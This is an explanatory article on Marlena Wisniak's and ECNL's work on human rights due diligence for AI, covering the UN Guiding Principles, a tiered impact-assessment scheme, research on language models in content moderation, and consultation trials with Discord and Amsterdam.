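# Marlena Wisniak on human rights due diligence for technology companies

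## Why Wisniak prefers human rights standards to voluntary AI ethics

Marlena Wisniak is a human rights lawyer and Head of Digital at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), an organisation in The Hague that works on civic freedoms, public participation and digital rights. Wisniak previously led the civil society and academic portfolios at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings technology companies together with academics and campaigners, and then oversaw content governance on Twitter's legal team. Tech Policy Press' *Marlena Wisniak*, a contributor biography, lists both posts; an older biography, Knight First Amendment Institute's *Marlena Wisniak*, also lists admission to the Swiss Bar and expertise in business and human rights. In *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, Wisniak (2025) examined how platforms affect human rights when they use large language models, the technology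 behind chatbots, to moderate content by deciding what to remove, rank, label or leave up.

Wisniak argues that companies that build or use AI should find out how it affects people's rights, involve those people and answer for the harm it causes, and that the law should require this. Wisniak starts from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UNGPs) rather than the principles for "ethical" or "responsible" AI that many technology companies write for themselves. The central process in the UNGPs is human rights due diligence, in which a company continually identifies, acts on, tracks and reports its harms to human rights.

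### The UN Guiding Principles

John Ruggie drafted the UNGPs, a set of 31 principles, as special representative of the UN Secretary-General, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them on 16 June 2011. They have three parts. States have a duty to protect people from abuses by businesses by making laws, enforcing them and punishing breaches. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means they should avoid harming people's rights and should deal with any harm they are involved in. People who are harmed should be able to get a remedy from a court, a public complaints body or a procedure run by the company.

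Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), a company cannot choose which human rights to respect. The minimum list is the International Bill of Human Rights (the Universal Declaration and the two covenants that turned it into treaty law) and core labour rights. The responsibility applies to companies of every size and sector, even where the state neglects its own obligations.

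Due diligence is how a company meets that responsibility. *AI, Human Rights and Engaging in Policymaking* (2022), Global Partners Digital's written summary of a webinar that Wisniak gave, includes the example of a hiring tool Amazon once built that marked applicants down for being women. Suppose an employer plans to use similar software.

1. **Assess.** Before introducing the tool, the employer works out whom it may affect and which rights are at stake. It draws on human rights expertise and consults the people concerned, or, where it cannot reach them, credible substitutes such as human rights defenders. It repeats the exercise before major changes and at intervals afterwards.
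2. **Act.** It gives a particular part of the business the responsibility, the budget and the authority to prevent or reduce the harm.
3. **Track.** It checks whether the fix worked, using indicators and feedback from inside and outside the company, including from affected people.
4. **Communicate.** It gives outsiders enough information to judge whether its response was adequate. Where the risk of severe harm is high, it reports formally.

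A company may include all this in its ordinary risk management, provided the process covers risks to people as well as risks to the company. The UN Global Compact's *Risks and opportunities from emerging technologies for human rights*, guidance from the UN's corporate responsibility initiative, extends the work beyond developers to companies that buy technology, which should look into how the supplier developed it, and to distributors, which should assess how it may affect end-users.

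Few companies can deal with every harm at once, so under the UNGPs they should start with the most severe. Severity has three components: scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and whether it can be undone. An employer can reopen a wrongly rejected job application, for example, but nobody can restore the years a dissident spends in jail after police use facial recognition to help put them there. Companies should also prioritize harms that would become permanent if they delayed. The ranking does not depend on the cost to the company.

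A company's responsibilities then depend on its connection to the harm. An employer that builds a biased hiring tool and rejects women with it *causes* discrimination, and must stop and help remedy the harm. A developer that knows of the bias and sells the tool without warning its customers plausibly *contributes*. It must end its own contribution, help with remedy, and use its leverage (its ability to change another party's conduct) to reduce any remaining harm. A cloud company that rents servers to the developer may be only *directly linked* to the discrimination through a business relationship. It need not provide the remedy itself, but it should use what leverage it has, try to gain more, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. These categories are harder to separate in practice, partly because the UNGPs count omissions as activities, so a developer that never tested for bias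 cannot use its inaction as a defense.

### The case against relying on company ethics

Critics of ethics programmes complain that the principles vary from one company to the next. Chatham House, the London policy institute, points out that ethics is a branch of philosophy and permits many versions, so companies are unsure of their responsibilities and individuals don't know what to expect. Caitlin Kraft-Buchman of the group Women at the Table called ethical principles "very a la carte" at a June 2025 panel, recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management* (2025), and said that everybody had agreed to human rights law. This slightly overstates the agreement, since not every state has ratified every treaty, but every state is party to at least some of the core ones.

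The next complaint is that ethics codes are hard to enforce. Courts do not award remedies for breaching them, and a company that wrote its own principles can rewrite them. By 2019 critics were calling principles that serve mainly to protect a reputation "ethics-washing", a term that appears in Amnesty International's *Ethical AI principles won't solve a human rights crisis* (2019). Saslow and Lorenz (2019) also raise the enforcement problem in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights*, and add that proposals for ethical guidelines often come from technology companies, while citizens have little say.

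Wisniak's material is most critical on participation. *Transparency, Stakeholder Engagement, Accountability*, Wisniak's slides for the webinar, lists AI design and deployment, privatised social services, infrastructure, funding and data under corporate power. Under lack of transparency, it includes companies' due diligence and risk management as well as their algorithms. A slide on the exclusion of affected communities names "corporate capture", which usually means that companies gain undue influence over the institutions that should check them, and "human rights washing", which usually means that they use the language of rights for show. According to Global Partners Digital's summary of the talk, Wisniak objected that people use the supposed lack of "technical skills" to shut communities out, and that confidentiality agreements keep relevant information from the public. Global Partners Digital,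 whose page for the series is dated 3 December 2021, ran the webinars for civil society groups, against whom the argument about technical skills is used.

The criticism in the phrase "human rights washing" also applies to the standards Wisniak prefers, because a company can use the UNGPs to improve its image as easily as it can use an ethics code. The campaign group Manushya Foundation makes the same complaint about OECD guidance on due diligence for AI, warning that due diligence could become "yet another PR tool".

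In September 2023 Wisniak and an ECNL colleague, Vanja Skoric, took the argument to the UN, whose technology envoy had invited papers for a planned advisory body on AI. Skoric and Wisniak (2023), in *Global AI Governance*, objected to treating AI solely as a matter of operational, business or security risk. Technical measures alone, they argued, cannot resolve tensions that are social, political or legal. They asked the UN to make human rights due diligence, including impact assessments, a key component of AI governance. The outcome of an assessment would decide what happened to a system:

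- a permanent ban, if the system is inherently incompatible with human rights;
- a moratorium and a fresh assessment, if its effects on rights are severe;
- regulation before deployment, for everything else.

Skoric and Wisniak conceded that impact assessments are "no silver bullet", and attached conditions taken from an earlier paper by ECNL and the research institute Data & Society. A body outside the company must have the power, under law or similarly robust norms, to demand changes to the system. The assessors must be independent of both the company and that body. The public must be able to scrutinise and contest the assessment, and people who suffer harm must have a route to redress. Neither the submission nor the slides criticise ethics codes by name, but both reflect the view, shared by critics of ethics, that a company should not be the only judge of its own conduct.

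Human rights do not make ethics redundant. When two rights conflict, such as privacy and free expression, somebody has to decide which gives way, and United Nations University's *AI Global Governance Human Rights and AI Ethics* argues that this takes moral and political philosophy. Chatham House answers that courts have decades of practice with human rights law's own method, which is to check whether a restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. That seems right for most disputes, but judging proportionality still takes moral reasoning, and Chatham House itself gives ethics a complementary role. At the 2025 panel, Richard Ringfield of the consultancy BSR raised a separate concern, that many of AI's largest effects, such as those on education or employment, may fall on society as a whole and be missed by a method built around individual rights. Jhalak Kakkar of the Centre for Communication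 Governance in India replied that lawyers are already extending rights such as privacy to groups. This only partly answers Ringfield, because a gradual change in how a whole society learns or works may harm no identifiable group.

### What companies publish

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that rates large companies on their effects on people and the planet, has assessed what technology companies disclose about AI. The sample consists of 200 companies in telecommunications, software, hardware and digital platforms, according to Wikirate, a platform for company data. The Alliance assessed them in 2025 as part of a study of 2,000 companies and published the results in January 2026, the week before the Davos meeting, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It reports the AI figures in *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*.

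| What the company made public | Companies out of 200 |
|---|---|
| AI principles | 77 (38%) |
| Respect for human rights within those principles | 41 |
| Commitment to a regional or international AI framework | 38 |
| An explanation of its internal AI governance | 24 |
| Proof of comprehensive human rights impact assessments of its AI | 0 |

The headline finding is that 38% of companies publish principles and none discloses the results of its human rights impact assessments, but the detailed findings are more qualified. Companies that claimed to carry out suitable assessments "rarely" disclosed their scope, the groups affected or the results, and an assessment that Microsoft commissioned of technology licensed to law enforcement came close to meeting the criteria. "None" therefore means that no company published evidence of a comprehensive assessment. Some companies may do more in private,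 and the UNGPs allow them to protect legitimate commercial secrets. But outsiders cannot check unpublished work, and under the UNGPs a company should be able to show that it respects rights as well as know that it does.

The figures support the complaint that principles are easy to adopt and commit a company to little. They also somewhat weaken the case for preferring human rights language. Forty-one companies mentioned human rights in their AI principles, but none produced evidence of a comprehensive assessment, so on this measure the mention made no difference. The language isn't spreading either. In the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), the share of companies with AI principles that mentioned human rights in them fell from 60% in 2023 to 53% in 2024, and 41 out of 77 is again 53%.

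Reluctance may not be the whole explanation. In 2024 the World Benchmarking Alliance called the lack of clear guidelines for assessing AI's effects on human rights a major obstacle. Outside pressure has also had some effect, even without a law behind it. Between 2022 and 2024 a coalition of investors that the Alliance convened approached 44 companies that had no public AI principles, and 19 of them published some during the campaign. A few acknowledged that the investors had prompted or hastened the decision. But publishing principles is the least demanding measure in the table, and the largest American cloud companies mostly avoided talking to the investors.

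### The replies

Companies can answer that the contrast between ethics and human rights is out of date. At the 2025 panel, Alexandria Walden of Google said the company's AI principles build on its commitment to the UNGPs, with the board reviewing human rights risks and technical teams expected to consider them. Walden acknowledged that Google does not do this perfectly. Elina Thorström described a similar structure at the Nordic telecoms group Telenor, whose values are meant to apply in every country where it operates. At a later panel, covered in Digital Watch's *AI That Empowers Safety Growth and Social Inclusion in Action*, Walden described Google's process in more detail, from requirements for each model and safeguards for each application to executive review and monitoring after launch. These accounts show that an ethics programme can carry human rights standards into a company's daily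 work, which critics who treat the two as rivals overlook. However, the accounts come from the companies' own staff and do not establish whether an assessment ever stopped or changed a product.

ECNL sees some value in voluntary measures as a first step towards regulation. In June 2023 it urged the European Commission to include AI impact assessments in a planned voluntary code of conduct for companies. The same request asked for a clear regulatory framework "beyond voluntary codes of conduct" and for rules on the timing, method, participation and oversight of the assessments. ECNL published the request without naming Wisniak, so it is evidence of the organisation's position and not directly of Wisniak's. The AI policy writer Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, defends this sequence in general terms, arguing that governments need evidence that a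 practice works in a voluntary setting before they write it into law.

The most damaging reply is that the UNGPs are voluntary for companies too. The principles create no new obligations under international law, and they separate a company's responsibility to respect rights from its legal liability, which national law defines. Uptake has been poor. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *2026 Benchmark Hub* (2026) found that fewer than 10% of the 2,000 companies it covered had assessed human rights risks in their supply chains, nearly fifteen years after the UN endorsed the principles. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty to protect human rights* (2023) surveyed the ten largest venture capital funds and two largest start-up accelerators that invest in generative AI, and found hardly any taking steps to safeguard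 human rights.

The UNGPs plainly carry more weight than a company's own code, but a person harmed by an AI system cannot sue on them alone. That person needs a national or European law that makes their content a legal duty. Some lawyers still object to calling the UNGPs "voluntary". Letnar Cernic (2025) argues that they have become the central binding instrument in the field, one that affected people use to prevent and punish abuses.

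So the objection defeats the claim that human rights standards are currently enforceable against companies while ethics codes are not, but it does not affect the argument about content. The UNGPs give every company the same list of rights, a process with defined steps, a place in that process for affected people, and a test of severity based on harm to the victim, not the company's finances. An ethics code may contain all of these, but only if the company chooses to include them. Under the UNGPs, governments should also consider a "smart mix" of voluntary and mandatory measures, so a legislature can adopt the standard instead of inventing one. Skoric and Wisniak drew that conclusion in 2023 when they called for legislative mandates to back impact assessments.

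Kakkar raised a possible drawback of compulsion at the 2025 panel. Companies may look harder for problems when finding one brings no automatic penalty, so strict enforcement could produce blander assessments. The Alliance's figures show little sign that weak enforcement has made companies more candid in public, though they cannot measure candour inside a company. But if a law penalises companies for failing to look for problems, or for failing to act on those they find, an honest assessment is safer for them.

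## Assessing what an AI system does to people's rights

The UNGPs require a company to assess its effects on human rights, but they contain no method for rating an AI system. ECNL drafted one in 2021, when the European Commission was planning robust safeguards for "high risk" AI only. ECNL responded to that plan in *Evaluating the Risk of AI Systems to Human Rights*, which has no named author. It argued that the plan would leave all other systems in a legal vacuum, put the burden of proof on the people subjected to them, and give developers a reason to classify their products as low risk.

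### ECNL's tiered proposal

Under the proposal, every system goes through a human rights impact assessment before anyone decides how to regulate it. A regulator or independent expert oversees the assessment, because ECNL did not want developers to judge their own products, and affected communities contribute to it. The assessors first ask whether the technology works for its purpose, whether something less intrusive could do the same job, and whether the purpose is legitimate. A bad answer can end the process at that stage. Where assessors cannot measure a risk, they should assume it is higher rather than lower.

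The assessment then leads to a ban, a moratorium or further regulation. Skoric and Wisniak later took this scheme to the UN. ECNL's candidates for a ban include facial recognition that enables unlawful mass surveillance, and risk assessment tools in criminal justice. ECNL wrote that a moratorium is legitimate only if a ban is a real possibility, "if not the default one", when assessors reassess the system.

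Any other system may go ahead under regulation. Assessors give it one of at least five risk levels (low, medium-low, medium, medium-high or high), which determines the safeguards the developer or deployer must put in place before launch. Whatever the level, both the developer and the deployer must also carry out human rights due diligence. The level can change later if the system or its surroundings change.

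Assessors set the level using five criteria:

- Product design covers the system's purpose and users, its data, its accuracy, and how much it does without human control.
- Severity of impact covers how many people the system affects, which groups they belong to, how intense the effect is, and what is at stake in each decision.
- Causal link covers whether anyone can trace a harm to the system and to a particular company, and how likely misuse is.
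- Compliance mechanisms are the company's internal controls, such as audits, testing, record-keeping and consultation with outsiders.
- Potential for remedy covers whether the harm is reversible, whether people can complain effectively, and whether local law puts the burden of proof on the developer.

For each criterion, assessors also ask whether marginalised groups suffer more of the harm, whether those groups took part in the assessment, and what the company records and discloses.

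Some of this is hard to apply. ECNL would place systems with severe effects under a moratorium, but it also uses severity to rank the remaining systems and doesn't define where "severe" begins. Companies would dispute that threshold, because a product that falls below it can be sold. Counting compliance mechanisms also allows good procedures to offset bad effects. A company with thorough audits gets a lower risk level, even if no audit has changed the product. ECNL does ask how well a company implements its controls, but an assessor needs access to the company's records to judge that.

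The causal criterion also treats a company's distance from a harm differently from the UNGPs. In ECNL's scheme, greater distance raises the risk level because a remote company finds it harder to prevent or repair the damage. Under the UNGPs, a company that is only directly linked to a harm has less responsibility than one that caused it. The two are compatible because the risk level measures danger to people, while the UNGPs allocate responsibility. A regulator should therefore not infer a developer's obligations from the risk level alone.

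ECNL left open how much each factor should count, what range of answers assessors may give (since yes or no is too crude), who has the authority and data to judge each criterion, and what scale the final score should use. Its sample scale for one question, "no; sometimes; often; never", includes both "no" and "never" but lacks "always", which suggests that the draft was at an early stage.

### What *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* found

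Four years later, Wisniak examined a single use of AI, large language models in content moderation, in much more depth. For *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, Wisniak and colleagues at ECNL reviewed more than 200 papers, mostly in computer science, and analysed this use under international human rights law. Wisniak also consulted campaigners, academics and company staff, including Meta's human rights team, machine-learning teams at Discord and researchers at Jigsaw, a Google unit. The work took about a year.

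The report covers nine rights, from privacy to remedy, and does not assign a risk level to any system. Wisniak states that the report does not follow the method of a formal human rights impact assessment, and offers it as a guide for companies that carry out their own assessments.

Its most distinctive finding is that a judgement a developer builds into a foundation model reaches every platform that uses the model, unless the platform finds and corrects it. Wisniak calls this "algorithmic monoculture". Few companies can afford to build a foundation model, so most platforms adapt one from a large developer, either by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples) or by giving it written instructions. If a model treats pro-Palestinian posts as terrorist content, for example, several platforms may silence the same people at once, and incitement that the model misses can stay online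 on all of them.

Wisniak also found that these models perform poorly during protests and crises. Models learn from patterns in their training data, in which protest is uncommon and war is rare. News outlets cover violent protests more than peaceful ones, which skews the data further, and new conflicts produce slurs and coded terms that did not exist when the developer trained the model. Wisniak gives the example of people who oppose an oppressive regime with phrases such as "destroy them", which software may classify as a threat. It may also miss real calls to violence that use unfamiliar words.

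The finding on remedy follows from platforms using models built by other companies. A platform could retrain its own software after a mistake, but it may not know why a rented model flagged a post, and the developer may not know either. Wisniak asks which company should correct the error, and calls for deeper analysis of when each one causes, contributes to or is linked to the harm.

These findings explain why Wisniak prefers notices and appeals to automated removal. Removal restricts speech, and on a large platform even an accurate model makes many mistakes. Wisniak expects both wrongful removals and missed abuse to harm marginalised groups most. A model can draft notices that help people challenge mistakes, for instance by naming the rule involved and the moments in an hour-long video that may break it. It can also sort simple cases from hard ones for human moderators. Huang (2024), whom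 Wisniak cites, similarly argued in *Content Moderation by LLM* that the models' real value lies in sorting cases, explaining decisions and helping reviewers rather than in greater accuracy.

Wisniak warns that the model's explanation may misrepresent how it reached the decision, so a fluent notice can mislead the user. Wisniak also warns that if software decides the appeal too, the user is asking one machine to check another. Wisniak would let models sort appeals but leave the substantive decisions to people.

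### An illustration: the deleted protest post

The following case and its scores are invented. A medium-sized platform uses another company's language model to delete violent posts automatically. On Thursday a user posts a call for a peaceful march on Saturday. The march's slogan, "destroy them", is aimed at the ruling party. The model classifies the post as incitement and the platform deletes it. The user appeals and wins, but the platform doesn't restore the post until Sunday, the day after the planned march.

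An assessor uses ECNL's criteria to rate a system before launch, not to judge a single deletion, and so has to anticipate this kind of error. Suppose the assessor scores each criterion from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk).

| Criterion | What the assessor finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Product design | The system deletes posts with no human check | 4 |
| Severity of impact | Errors can disrupt political organising in a tense country | 4 |
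| Causal link | Two companies shape each decision and neither can fully trace it | 4 |
| Compliance mechanisms | The platform logs every deletion and audits a monthly sample | 2 |
| Potential for remedy | Appeals usually succeed but take three days | 3 |

With equal weights, the average is 3.4, which rounds to medium. If severity counts three times, the average is 3.57, which rounds to medium-high, and the platform may need extra safeguards before it can launch. Whoever sets the weights can therefore change the result even when the facts about the system stay the same. An assessor who considered the suppression of protest "severe" would have imposed a moratorium before getting to the scores.

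Under the UNGPs, the platform *caused* the harm, because it chose to delete posts without human review. It should restore the post, help remedy the damage and change the system. If the developer knew that the model misread political slogans and still marketed it for unsupervised moderation, it plausibly *contributed* to the harm and shares the duty to provide a remedy. If it disclosed the weakness and prohibited unsupervised removal, it is probably only *directly linked* to the harm and should use its leverage, for example by enforcing its terms of use.

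When one company develops a model and another runs the platform that uses it, the split matters less to a user whose post has just been deleted than Wisniak implies. The platform can restore the post without understanding the model, so the user should appeal to the platform. Preventing the next deletion is harder, because it may require changes that only the developer can make.

### How the findings compare with newer evidence

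Wisniak has acknowledged the limits of the evidence. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation*, Wisniak described much of the work as "me trying to envision harms and then probe it with engineers". Several platforms gave only vague information in off-the-record calls. This approach can identify plausible harms but cannot measure how often they happen.

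The evidence of harm from older tools is firmer. Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025) records a June 2025 panel that Wisniak moderated. On it, Marwa Fatafta of the digital rights group Access Now said that Meta had lowered its software's confidence threshold for acting on Arabic content from 85% to 25% during a crisis. Fatafta also said that software removing terrorist content in Arabic was wrong 77% of the time. These examples appear to concern earlier classifiers, so they support the worry about crises but don't show that language models repeat the errors at the same rate.

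In April 2025 Wisniak knew of no independent research that confirmed companies' claims about accuracy. That gap has since narrowed. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky that they had labelled by hand under its rules. One set was 1,000 random posts, 2.7% of which people judged unsafe.

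| System, on random posts | Flags that were correct | Unsafe posts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 (Google) | 55% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 (Google, open-weight) | 42% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 31% | 58% |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 100% | 12% |

Wisniak's report cites a 2024 study in which a language model correctly left 92.3% of acceptable content alone but caught only 43.1% of violations. In another set, made up of posts that closely resembled moderated ones but that Bluesky had left up, the newer models caught between 84% and 88% of the unsafe posts. The tests are not directly comparable, but the 43.1% figure now looks dated.

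Even with this improvement, there is still a case against automatic removal. Gemini's figures imply that it would wrongly flag about 15 of every 1,000 random posts, while Bluesky's more cautious system wrongly flagged none in the sample. The estimate is rough, because the sample contained only about 27 unsafe posts. But a platform that replaced its existing system with automatic deletion by one of these models would remove far more abuse and far more legitimate speech. Having a person check each flag would keep much of the gain and avoid many of the wrongful removals. Wisniak recommends something close to this.

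More reassuringly, none of the models flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified organisations, including news outlets, universities and NGOs. This weakens the concern that models will routinely mistake civil society groups for extremists, at least when the groups are established and verified, though informal protest networks are a harder case.

#### Do errors really spread?

The new evidence on shared models is mixed. Majumdar and colleagues found that detailed policy instructions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and improved their overall performance by up to 25%. A platform can therefore change a general-purpose model's behaviour considerably without retraining it, so the developer's defaults are easier to override than Wisniak feared. But Wisniak had named Llama Guard, Meta's specialised safety model, as an example of a model whose built-in decisions smaller platforms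 would inherit. It performed much worse than the general model on which Meta had built it, and supplying Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap.

Neumann and Turk (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that even a full written policy cannot completely govern a model's behaviour.

Different models may also make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This extends Wisniak's concern and weakens the report's advice that platforms use several models. However, answering multiple-choice questions differs from moderating content, and *xList-Hate* (2026)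 cites research in which different language models often disagreed markedly about the same content.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, contend that critics have exaggerated the dangers of monoculture. In their main example, hiring, if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten miss out whether or not employers share an algorithm. This argument does not apply well to content removal, because platforms do not have a fixed number of posts to keep. Hedden and Raghavan accept that when a fixed cutoff score decides each case, a person has a better chance with several different algorithms. Automated removal usually works this way. Their argument applies better to ranking posts, because users' attention is limited. They also point out that discrimination may be easier to detect and eliminate when it comes from a single algorithm. By the same logic, a developer that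 corrects its model can help every platform that uses it.

#### Marginalised speech and explanations

Later research supports the finding on marginalised speech, though much of the evidence comes from older models. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight models and an older moderation tool on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities sometimes use with pride. Members of those communities had labelled the posts, and no system reliably matched their judgement. All did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. Several of the models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2024, so current ones may do better. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tested moderation criteria separately and found that models with good overall scores overreacted to surface-level signals on one of them.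 A slogan such as "destroy them" could plausibly trigger this error.

Chance and Chang also found that giving models explicit definitions changed their justifications more than their decisions. This complicates Wisniak's preferred uses, because a platform could improve its notices without making its moderation fairer. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap at Facebook between the precise rules users see and the less predictable way AI enforces them. A notice that cites a rule is useful for an appeal, but it is weak evidence of why the model made its decision.

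The Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* (2025), which summarizes a discussion among the human rights initiative's members, reports that platforms' safety teams were expanding their use of language models to manage appeals and draft notices. Wisniak's description of the field as largely experimental may therefore be out of date for these tasks. It remains more accurate for unsupervised moderation, which Neumann and Turk described as uncommon in July 2026, partly because of cost. Majumdar and colleagues paid $26 to $49 to run Gemini over their 4,000 posts. At that rate, checking the 1.14 billion Bluesky posts they collected over ten months would cost roughly $7 million to $14 million.

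The claim about protests and crises is still the least tested. Members of the Global Network Initiative still saw weaknesses in crises and in languages other than English, but none of these measurements looks at protest posts separately or tracks how a model performs in the first days of a conflict. A proper test would need posts from real protests, in the languages protesters use, labeled by people who know the local politics.

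## Involving affected people, and what work with companies taught

People who know the local politics and slang rarely help to design moderation systems. Wisniak told Hendrix that companies largely exclude affected communities from this work. Developers improve language models by having people rate their answers and by "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. In Wisniak's experience, the people who do this usually come from Stanford, Silicon Valley or similarly elite places, though her impression comes from conversations rather than a survey. ECNL's *Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle* adds that developers typically consult the people most affected after they have built the product.

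ECNL's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement* is a guide for companies and public bodies that want to involve outsiders in designing AI. ECNL wrote it with SocietyInside, a group that researches trust and governance, and released it in March 2023 to support human rights impact assessments. Amari Porter, an ECNL fellow at Stanford University, revised it in 2025 under Wisniak's supervision. Porter interviewed specialists and added material on large language models. More than 300 people and groups have contributed since the project began in 2021.

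### How the framework works

ECNL and SocietyInside's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025) has the same three elements as the original: shared purpose, trustworthy process and visible impact. It defines engagement as requiring that participants have a real influence on the organisation's decisions, so a company that only informs or persuades people is communicating with them rather than engaging them.

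To create a *shared purpose*, the company and the participants agree on an aim that goes beyond the company's interests. A platform might want fewer complaints about bullying, while its teenage users want protection that doesn't delete their jokes. The company finds a supporter on its board and allies in departments such as engineering, legal, finance and sales. It also sets up an advisory panel of insiders and outsiders, ideally early enough for the panel to help define the purpose. Participants should be able to refuse or dispute what the company proposes.

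A *trustworthy process* then involves four steps.

1. The company admits its limits. It tells people in advance what it cannot change, and they decide whether to take part. A worksheet lists the worries each side may bring. Developers may think outsiders "don't know enough to be relevant", and outsiders may expect another box-ticking exercise.
2. It decides when to involve people. The main opportunities come when it defines the product's purpose, assembles the data, prepares to launch and monitors the system in use. On data, ECNL and SocietyInside give the example of software that assesses the risk posed by air passengers. If it counts the distance from a passenger's home to the airport, it may indirectly reveal ethnicity or income.
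3. It decides whom to involve. Staff ask whose daily life the product will change, who cannot easily avoid it, and who has relevant expertise or experience. They then plot each group on a chart of impact against influence. Migrants who face risk assessments at a border have high impact and low influence, meaning that the system affects them greatly and they have little say in it. Where the company cannot reach a group directly, it can turn to proxies such as representative organisations, researchers or family members.
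4. It chooses the methods, such as interviews, discussion groups, polls or joint design work. ECNL and SocietyInside recommend independent facilitators whom participants trust, payment for people's time, and help with travel and childcare. They also ask companies to consider participants' safety, because in some countries even attending a meeting about human rights can be dangerous.

For *visible impact*, the company first gets the support of the departments that will have to act on the results. It analyses what people said, decides which suggestions to adopt, and records its reasons for rejecting the others. It reports all this to the participants, hears their reactions and considers further changes before final deployment. Finally, it evaluates the exercise with the participants' help. How the company weighs suggestions can also affect the outcome. If it adds up votes, more influential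 groups can outweigh marginalised ones. If it ranks suggestions by urgency instead, its own developers still decide which to implement. ECNL and SocietyInside therefore want participants to help design the weighting.

ECNL's guidance is unclear about how much impact engagement must have. According to the web page announcing its *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), engagement is meaningful only if it produces "concrete outcomes", which range from significant changes to a product to abandoning it when nobody can reduce the risks. In the framework itself, a "significant contribution to decision-making" is enough, and a company may decline a recommendation if it explains why. A company could therefore consult widely, change nothing and still argue that it had complied. The draft evaluation tool has no pass mark, so it does not settle the question.

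### The Discord trial

Discord is a chat platform popular with video game players. Its Safety Machine Learning team was developing models to flag and moderate abuse and harassment and to educate users, with a focus on teenagers. The trial began before the team had designed a product. Wisniak told Hendrix that the consultations covered whether software should remove messages, nudge users to reconsider them, or not intervene. They concerned older kinds of machine learning as well as language models.

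ECNL's *From theory to practice* (2025) lists five engagements:

| Date | Place | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | MozFest, Amsterdam | Technical experts in digital rights |
| September 2024 | Global Gathering, Lisbon | Advocates from the Global Majority (people of colour and people in the Global South) |
| October 2024 | Discord's headquarters, San Francisco | Experts in AI and content moderation |
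| January–February 2025 | Online | Young people |
| February 2025 | RightsCon, Taipei | Content moderation experts from the Asia-Pacific region |

Discord's *Designing safer player spaces with AI* counts six events and lists casual players and teenagers from partner organisations among the participants. Neither organisation explains the difference. The youth consultation ran over two months, so Discord may have counted more than one of its sessions. The revised framework dates the trial to 2023–2024, which excludes the last two engagements. ECNL was already planning a trial with an unnamed social media platform in March 2023.

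Most of the sessions were for experts and advocates. The framework's own chart lists advocacy groups and researchers as having high influence and low impact, the opposite of the people a company should start with. Some of the advocates may have suffered online harassment themselves, but only the youth consultation clearly centred on the product's intended users. ECNL acknowledged that it had relied heavily on existing partnerships because it had little time to build new ones.

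The Mott Foundation and the Omidyar Network paid for ECNL's work. Discord, the company ECNL was advising, gave it no money but covered travel, venues, catering and compensation for people who took part online. The trial therefore still depended on Discord, and ECNL wrote that relying on the company's resources created "an inherent imbalance". Routine administration, including sending gift cards to participants, took more time than ECNL had expected.

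ECNL said it was "deeply satisfied", and Soomin Jun, who works on AI safety at Discord, called the experience "incredibly valuable". Discord reported that teammates may bond through talk that sounds aggressive to an outsider, while subtle harassment can go unnoticed. Teenagers and young adults told the company how fast their language changes and how sarcasm can reverse a message's meaning. Discord concluded that it needs to keep updating its training data and testing its models against new slang. It also wants to avoid wrongly flagging harmless messages, particularly in languages with little training data. Hearing this before building a model could change what a team tests for, though little of it would surprise a moderation specialist.

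### The Amsterdam scan bikes

ECNL's other trial was with the City of Amsterdam, whose Computer Vision Team was developing a bicycle with cameras to recognise objects in the street, such as construction containers, scaffolding and portable toilets. City of Amsterdam (2024) describes an August 2023 survey of 862 residents, about 66% of whom felt positive about the scanning cars already in use, although many worried about privacy. The team used the survey to recruit people for later meetings. ECNL's *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development* (2025) describes these as a focus group of about 40 and a panel of 15 that deliberately included critics of AI. The city set aside €30,000 for participation and required AI suppliers bidding for the work to facilitate it.

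In the design sessions, residents discussed four options for data, from storing many images to keeping only locations. They recommended lights and recognisable stickers for the bikes, and the city added both. ECNL also reports that the city changed how long it keeps data and when, where and how often it scans, but does not give the old and new rules.

Members of the focus group also asked whether the vehicle should exist at all. The team allowed discussion of that question and of less intrusive alternatives, and the project continued. Residents clearly influenced how the city scans its streets, but it is harder to tell whether they could have stopped the scanning. The process added months to the usual development time, and some people involved felt it was slowing the work rather than improving it.

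In its own account of the trial, the City of Amsterdam credits several universities and research partners but does not mention ECNL. The trial is good evidence that consultation can change a product, but the omission makes it weaker evidence that this framework caused the change.

### What the trials taught about companies

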